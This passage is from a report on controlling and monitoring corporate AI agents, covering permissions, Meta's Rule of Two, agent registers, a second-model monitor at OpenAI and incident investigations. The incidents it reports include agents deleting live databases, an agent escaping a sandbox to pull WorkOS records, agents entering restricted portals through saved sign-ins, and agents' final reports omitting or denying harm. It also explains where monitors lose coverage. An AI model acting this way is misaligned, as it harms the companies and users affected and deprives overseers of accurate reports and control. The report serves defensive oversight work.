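Narrow permissions tend to widen because people complain when a missing permission makes an agent's task fail, but don't notice an unnecessary one until something goes wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems to avoid delays, then never reviews that access after launch. In this example, an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments.

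Reviewing each of the 4,000 or more agents that Stripe's employees had built before Kai for 15 minutes every quarter would take at least 1,000 hours a quarter, or about two full-time jobs. A careful review could easily take longer, because the reviewer has to find out what the agent does before judging which permissions it needs.

Strict rules also block legitimate work. Kodathala tested the aiAuthZ gateway on simulated banking tasks, with a rule that agents could pay only known recipients. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the agents made on an attacker's behalf, but it also blocked a genuine first payment to a new recipient. On tasks with no attack, the success rate fell from 100% to 80% for both models tested. Neither model had completed an attack without the gateway, so blocking the seven calls may not have prevented any losses.

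A company could have a person review first payments instead of refusing them, which would fix this problem but add another approval step. Goel also points out that errors in a detailed policy can create new security holes. A few simple limits that people understand may therefore be safer than hundreds of precise ones that nobody has time to maintain.

### Official guidance and unfinished standards

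The six agencies, which include the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave the most detailed official advice in guidance published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Besides separate identities and approval steps, they recommend credentials that expire when the job ends and a central check on every request. Some systems check permissions only when an agent starts, so the agent can keep access that an administrator has since removed.

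Standards are less advanced. For their planned NIST project, Booth and colleagues list existing ones that companies could adapt:

- OAuth, for issuing tokens that grant limited access
- OpenID Connect, which uses OAuth to confirm who is signing in
- SPIFFE, for giving running programs a cryptographic identity
- SCIM, for creating and removing accounts across many systems
- Next Generation Access Control, for detailed rules based on the attributes of users and data

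The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, already uses OAuth. Booth and colleagues also list data-flow tracking as an interest and plan to start with agents inside organisations.

Progress has been slow. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, but in November *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration project as planned. A separate proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, was an individual draft with no official status when OpenAI cited it in August. Companies can already use OAuth to issue tokens with narrow permissions, but they have to decide themselves which permissions each task needs.

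### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposes a simpler test for prompt injection. Under its Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval. The reasoning is that a thief needs a way to plant an instruction, something worth taking and a way to get it out, so removing any one of them stops the theft. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can change live systems (B and C), so the company removes A by filtering everything the agent reads by who wrote it.

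A developer can apply this test before writing any code, which is an advantage over a long policy. But deciding which input is trustworthy can be hard. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the planted text came from an ordinary user of the company's own system.

The rule also doesn't cover most of the real-world harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued, because that harm involved no attacker. A coding agent that reads only its employer's files and can change a live database complies with the rule, but it could still delete that database, as Replit's agent did. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive permissions.

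The rule would have required supervision for Summer Yue's email agent because it read strangers' messages, had access to a private inbox and could delete things. That supervision is reliable only if code enforces it, so that the agent can't skip or forget it.

### Do agents need new controls?

Ordinary access management may well be enough if companies actually apply it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners argue that AI systems are IT systems and that companies should manage them within their existing security frameworks. Wrong targets and unchecked authority caused most of the catalogued real-world incidents, and Wang and colleagues recommend least privilege, a principle from the 1970s, to limit the damage from such mistakes. Amazon itself attributes the Kiro outage to an ordinary fault, a role with too many permissions.

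ADAPT makes the opposing case that ordinary permissions assume the employee who holds them will interpret the situation before acting. An agent with access to customer records and email might send sensitive details outside the company without exceeding either permission. The six agencies partly agree, acknowledging that controls designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents.

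As the first view holds, a company that lets agents use live credentials has little reason to buy a specialised product before it fixes that. But conventional roles can't distinguish a routine invoice from a new contract, or stop an agent from publishing a file it is allowed to read. For those cases, a company needs limits for each task and rules about where data may go. Neither idea is new, but ordinary offices could mostly manage without them while employees made the decisions.

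Until standards and tests improve, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Amazon's employees can already use agents to trigger code deployments, and Stripe's can use them to work with customer data.

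## What can monitoring catch, and what has it missed?

A company that lets agents deploy code or read customer data needs to find out quickly when one does something wrong. Most monitoring combines four sources of information, which differ widely in what they cover and how soon anyone can act on them.

| Layer | What it can show | What it usually misses | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | Which agents exist, who owns them and where they run | What an agent is doing right now | Before an incident, or when someone needs to find the owner |
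| Activity logs | Each action, its time and the account used | Why the agent acted, and often who asked | Within seconds if software reads them, otherwise whenever a person looks |
| Alerts | Sudden changes in volume, timing or destination | A single harmful action that looks normal | Seconds to minutes |
| Review by a second model | The whole session, including the request and tool results | Dangers that appear nowhere in the session | Usually after the action |

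All four only provide warning. The company also needs a way to stop the agent and cancel its credentials.

### Finding the agents

Microsoft keeps a register of its employees' agents in its own product, Agent 365. Each entry lists the agent's name, ID, type, owner and status, as well as where employees built it and where they use it, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026). Administrators use the register to find ownerless, unused or duplicate agents. They also look for sudden rises in an agent's popularity, which could mean that the agent is useful or that a risk is spreading. One new agent, Cowork, became the company's most widely used agent within weeks.

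Microsoft counted more than 100,000 agents on its systems while it was still planning to use the product across the company. VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents* puts the number at more than 500,000. Employees may have built several hundred thousand more, or the register may have found agents that nobody had counted. Either way, there are too many for people to review by hand.

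According to Microsoft, the register covers agents with their own identity, agents that administrators add themselves, and "shadow agents", which employees run without approval. Shadow agents are the hardest to list completely because a script on an employee's laptop that signs in with the employee's own password can look like the employee. VentureBeat reports that nearly a third of agents at Fortune 500 companies are unsanctioned, but its figures come from Microsoft, which sells the register.

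Registering an agent also reveals little about how it behaves. The Hacker News' *Why "Shady AI" is Security's Next Big Governance Problem* (2026) points out that the agent behind Meta's two-hour data exposure in March was an approved tool, so a complete register would have listed it without preventing the exposure.

### Separating the agent from its user

Logs are more useful if they record both the agent and the person it was working for. Microsoft's agentType field records the agent, but only for systems that use Microsoft's identity service. An agent that controls a web browser can bypass such labels, because websites detect only the signed-in account.

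Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. Five models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. A real portal would probably have logged these entries as visits by the account's owner.

To find out what happened in such a case, an investigator needs a second log from the software that runs the agent. That log can show who made the request, which tool the agent called and when. The investigator then matches it with the portal's log, which is easy if both contain the same request number. If they share only a time, and the employee was also using the portal at 10:14, the investigator may not be able to tell the employee's actions from the agent's.

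### Five days inside WorkOS

WorkOS sells sign-in and audit-log software. In October 2026, an outside security researcher's AI agent got into one of WorkOS's internal sales tools, which combined customer records, support discussions and excerpts from Slack. The tool accepted the agent's credential, so WorkOS faced the same detection problem as a company whose own agent reads more than it should.

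The first confirmed access was on October 25, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). On October 30, the agent retrieved records in bulk. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and staff traced the queries to the sales tool. By then the bulk retrieval had ended.

WorkOS lists four gaps: the tool was reachable from the internet, it accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines, it had no rate limit, and monitoring didn't detect the activity soon enough. The tool was on an old platform that lacked the protections WorkOS had already given most of its other internal tools.

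An alert on request volume might have caught the agent on October 30, but probably not on October 25, unless it had also made a lot of requests that day. An alert on the credential could have caught its first use, because nobody should ever use a developer's test credential on a live system. A rate limit would have slowed the agent, leaving more time to stop it. WorkOS hasn't said how many records the agent took, but at 60 records a minute, for example, 50,000 would take almost 14 hours.

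WorkOS's logs showed what the intruder did much more clearly than why. In its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the company said that the intruder had used AI software built for attacks, and linked to reports about criminals and spies who use such tools. A researcher who read the bulletin came forward and explained that an agent had escaped from a sandbox during a benchmark test. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm found that the researcher's request details and timestamps matched the company's logs.

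That is good evidence of who was responsible, but weaker evidence that the escape was an accident. The logs can't establish that the researcher deleted the data, as WorkOS reports, so the company relies on the researcher's word for that. Nobody has publicly explained how the agent got out of the sandbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026).

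WorkOS is adding alerts for unusual access patterns. Since November 3 it has also regularly tested its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX, the attack software the researcher's agent was using. These tests should find exposed tools before another intruder does.

### A second model as reviewer

An alert triggered by high activity won't catch one bad command among thousands of ordinary ones, so OpenAI has a second model review the sessions of its employees' coding agents. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* identifies the second model as GPT-5.4.

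The system reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months, according to IT Brief Australia. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the agents. None reached the highest level, reserved for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. The alerts averaged about seven a day, so a small team can read every one.

The small number of alerts could mean that serious misbehaviour is rare or that the monitor misses it. OpenAI's main evidence for the monitor is that it flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's account as posted on the forum LessWrong, questions this evidence. The objection is reasonable, because employees report only what they notice. The comparison suggests that the monitor does at least as well as OpenAI's staff,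 but it can't show what both miss.

Monitors also can't catch activity they don't cover. In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of agent activity was outside its monitoring, mostly in custom or local set-ups. Bot Mutiny reports that outside testers later estimated that around 10% of eligible internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, went unmonitored between May and July. The two figures may cover different kinds of traffic, and coverage may have fallen as use grew, but the gap is still large. Out of 10 million sessions, 0.1% would be 10,000 unmonitored sessions and 10% would be a million. OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

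Full coverage wouldn't catch everything either. OpenAI's monitor commonly finds agents getting around restrictions, being deceptive or hiding uncertainty. An agent that wipes a live database by running the project's tests may do none of these. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions. In 64 of them, a tool's output had already shown the danger, so a careful reviewer could have raised an alarm. In the other 100, a reviewer with only the session to read would have seen little sign of danger until the damage was done.

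OpenAI's system checked actions after they happened, and the company planned to move towards blocking risky ones beforehand. Blocking them would prevent more harm, but the agent would have to wait for each check, and a false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

### Stopping an agent

To stop an agent, someone has to both halt the program and cancel its credentials. If they only halt the program, a scheduled job may start it again, and any token it has copied elsewhere still works. A program left running without its credentials may find others. Some systems accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so cancelling it may not take effect immediately. If the agent has been using an employee's sign-in, cancelling that sign-in also locks out the employee.

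Companies rarely publish how long they take to respond to an intrusion. WorkOS removed public access to its sales tool on the day it noticed the intrusion, but was still securing the tool's sign-in and replacing the credentials of connected services the next day.

Products for managing agents have tended to list agents before offering ways to control them. When Microsoft (2026) put Agent 365 on general sale in May, it scheduled alerts and blocking for a preview in June. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Agent 365's register could also list agents hosted by Amazon and Google before it could start, stop or delete them. Until then, an administrator who spotted a suspicious agent on either service would have had to stop it some other way.

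Some failures happen too fast for even a good stop button to help. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for anyone to read an alert and respond. Monitoring is much better at limiting harm that continues or builds up, such as weeks of published screenshots. To prevent a single irreversible action, a company needs narrow permissions or an approval step.

### What the agent reports

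Reading an agent's final message is the easiest check and probably the one most employees rely on, but it is unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that the final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers didn't report how many messages denied the harm and how many just failed to mention it, so the figures don't measure how often agents lied. An agent can't report damage it hasn't noticed. If it unknowingly wipes a table while repairing a search function, its report that "the search works and the tests pass" may still be true.

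Asking the agent for a more honest summary won't fix that. In 15 of the 164 harmful sessions, the agent even quoted the evidence of the danger but didn't treat it as a risk. An independent check of the result works better, such as the script that looked for missing records in the Replit rebuild. The check takes almost no effort to run, but someone has to decide in advance which data to count.

### Is it a leak or an invention?

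An agent can also appear to have caused harm when it hasn't. Meta launched a consumer agent called Muse in September 2026, and its employees report problems with it in an internal feedback group. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters reviewed. One employee, who had been using Muse for fishing forecasts, received two bank balances, $2,722.58 and $5,899.57. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. Others received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and orders they hadn't placed.

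A member of Meta's AI team blamed hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. According to the explanation quoted in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), built-in prompts told Muse to engage users between sessions, and what it invented tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics". This is plausible, since a model told to offer an update when it has none may well invent one, and it can produce a balance that is exact to the cent as easily as a round number. Ma also says the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations". Reuters said it couldn't establish whether Muse had leaked real data or made it up, and this more cautious account is better supported because the confirmation seems to have come only from Meta.

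In another employee's case, Muse's access was real, although her complaint looked like the same kind of error. Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she didn't recall connecting. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. It got the text from notifications on an Android phone, and used screenshots and accessibility settings on an Apple laptop. Both methods bypassed the tool that is meant for connecting apps. Signal's encryption didn't prevent this because it only protects messages as they travel between devices, not once they are displayed.

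The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so the tests confirmed that it could get access but didn't reproduce the unprompted reminder. A colleague of the employee found that the notification permission was on by default, while Meta says Android users must opt in. Meta also says employees have different versions of Muse from the public, which might explain the disagreement.

To find out where the bank balances came from, an investigator would need a record of everything that entered the model's input before it wrote the message. If the figure $2,722.58 is in that record, the investigator can trace which tool supplied it and whose account it came from. If it isn't, and the record is complete, Muse probably invented the number. If the record leaves out notifications or the agent's stored memory, the investigator can't rule out a leak.

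Engineers can also test for leaks without reading anyone's real data. They could put a distinctive false balance in one test account and watch for it in others. This would find a common fault quickly but could easily miss a rare one. To investigate a complaint about a particular message, they would still need the full record, which for an agent like Muse contains people's bank details and private conversations.

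### The log as a target

Meta ran into this risk in June 2026 with data it had collected for another purpose. In April it had started recording its US employees' activity on their work laptops to train AI models to use software as people do. The tool collected mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screen content, according to employees quoted in *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

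In May, more than 1,600 employees signed a petition warning that the collection could lead to breaches and unauthorised disclosure. The next month, Meta told staff that data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone in the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the exposed data included full prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data. HR Brew's *Meta's employee-tracking AI tool put on hold after exposing sensitive data internally*, citing Quartz, reports that it also included one employee's tax and medical records.

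Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, admitted that the programme had not met the standards set in its privacy review. Meta rated the incident SEV 2, on a scale where 0 is the worst, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes*. It paused the programme, and Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described it as suspended in mid-September.

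A detailed agent log would contain much of the same material as these recordings, although no agent caused this exposure and the recordings weren't meant for overseeing agents. Employees type prompts about colleagues' performance, their own health and customers' complaints, and the agent's tools return whole documents. A company that collects all of this in one place creates a store more revealing than most of the systems its agents use.

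### Watching agents without watching staff

Monitoring an agent that works for an employee also reveals information about the employee. Microsoft's administrators used Agent 365 to analyse, within minutes, session activity and location information for Cowork's 58,000 users. This information could help them spot a stolen account, but it could also show a manager where each employee was working.

A company can reduce the conflict by storing records of what agents did separately from the content of those actions. Security staff routinely need to know which agent acted, for whom, on which system and when, but they rarely need the text of the prompt. The company could keep the text for a shorter time, let only a few investigators open it and log each time they do. Once the text is deleted, though, the company can no longer answer some questions, such as where Muse got a bank balance.

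Using the same logs to judge employees would make the logs less useful for security and worse for privacy. Some Amazon staff gave their agents unnecessary work to climb a ranking. Such work raises the normal level of activity, so an agent that is reading too much stands out less. Employees who expect a manager to read their prompts may also move to agents that the company can't see, which are already the hardest to register.

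Before suspending its recording programme, Meta let staff turn it off briefly for sensitive tasks such as booking a personal appointment. That is reasonable for employees, but nobody should be able to turn off the recording of an agent's actions, because the agent would still have the employee's permissions and there would be no record of how it used them.
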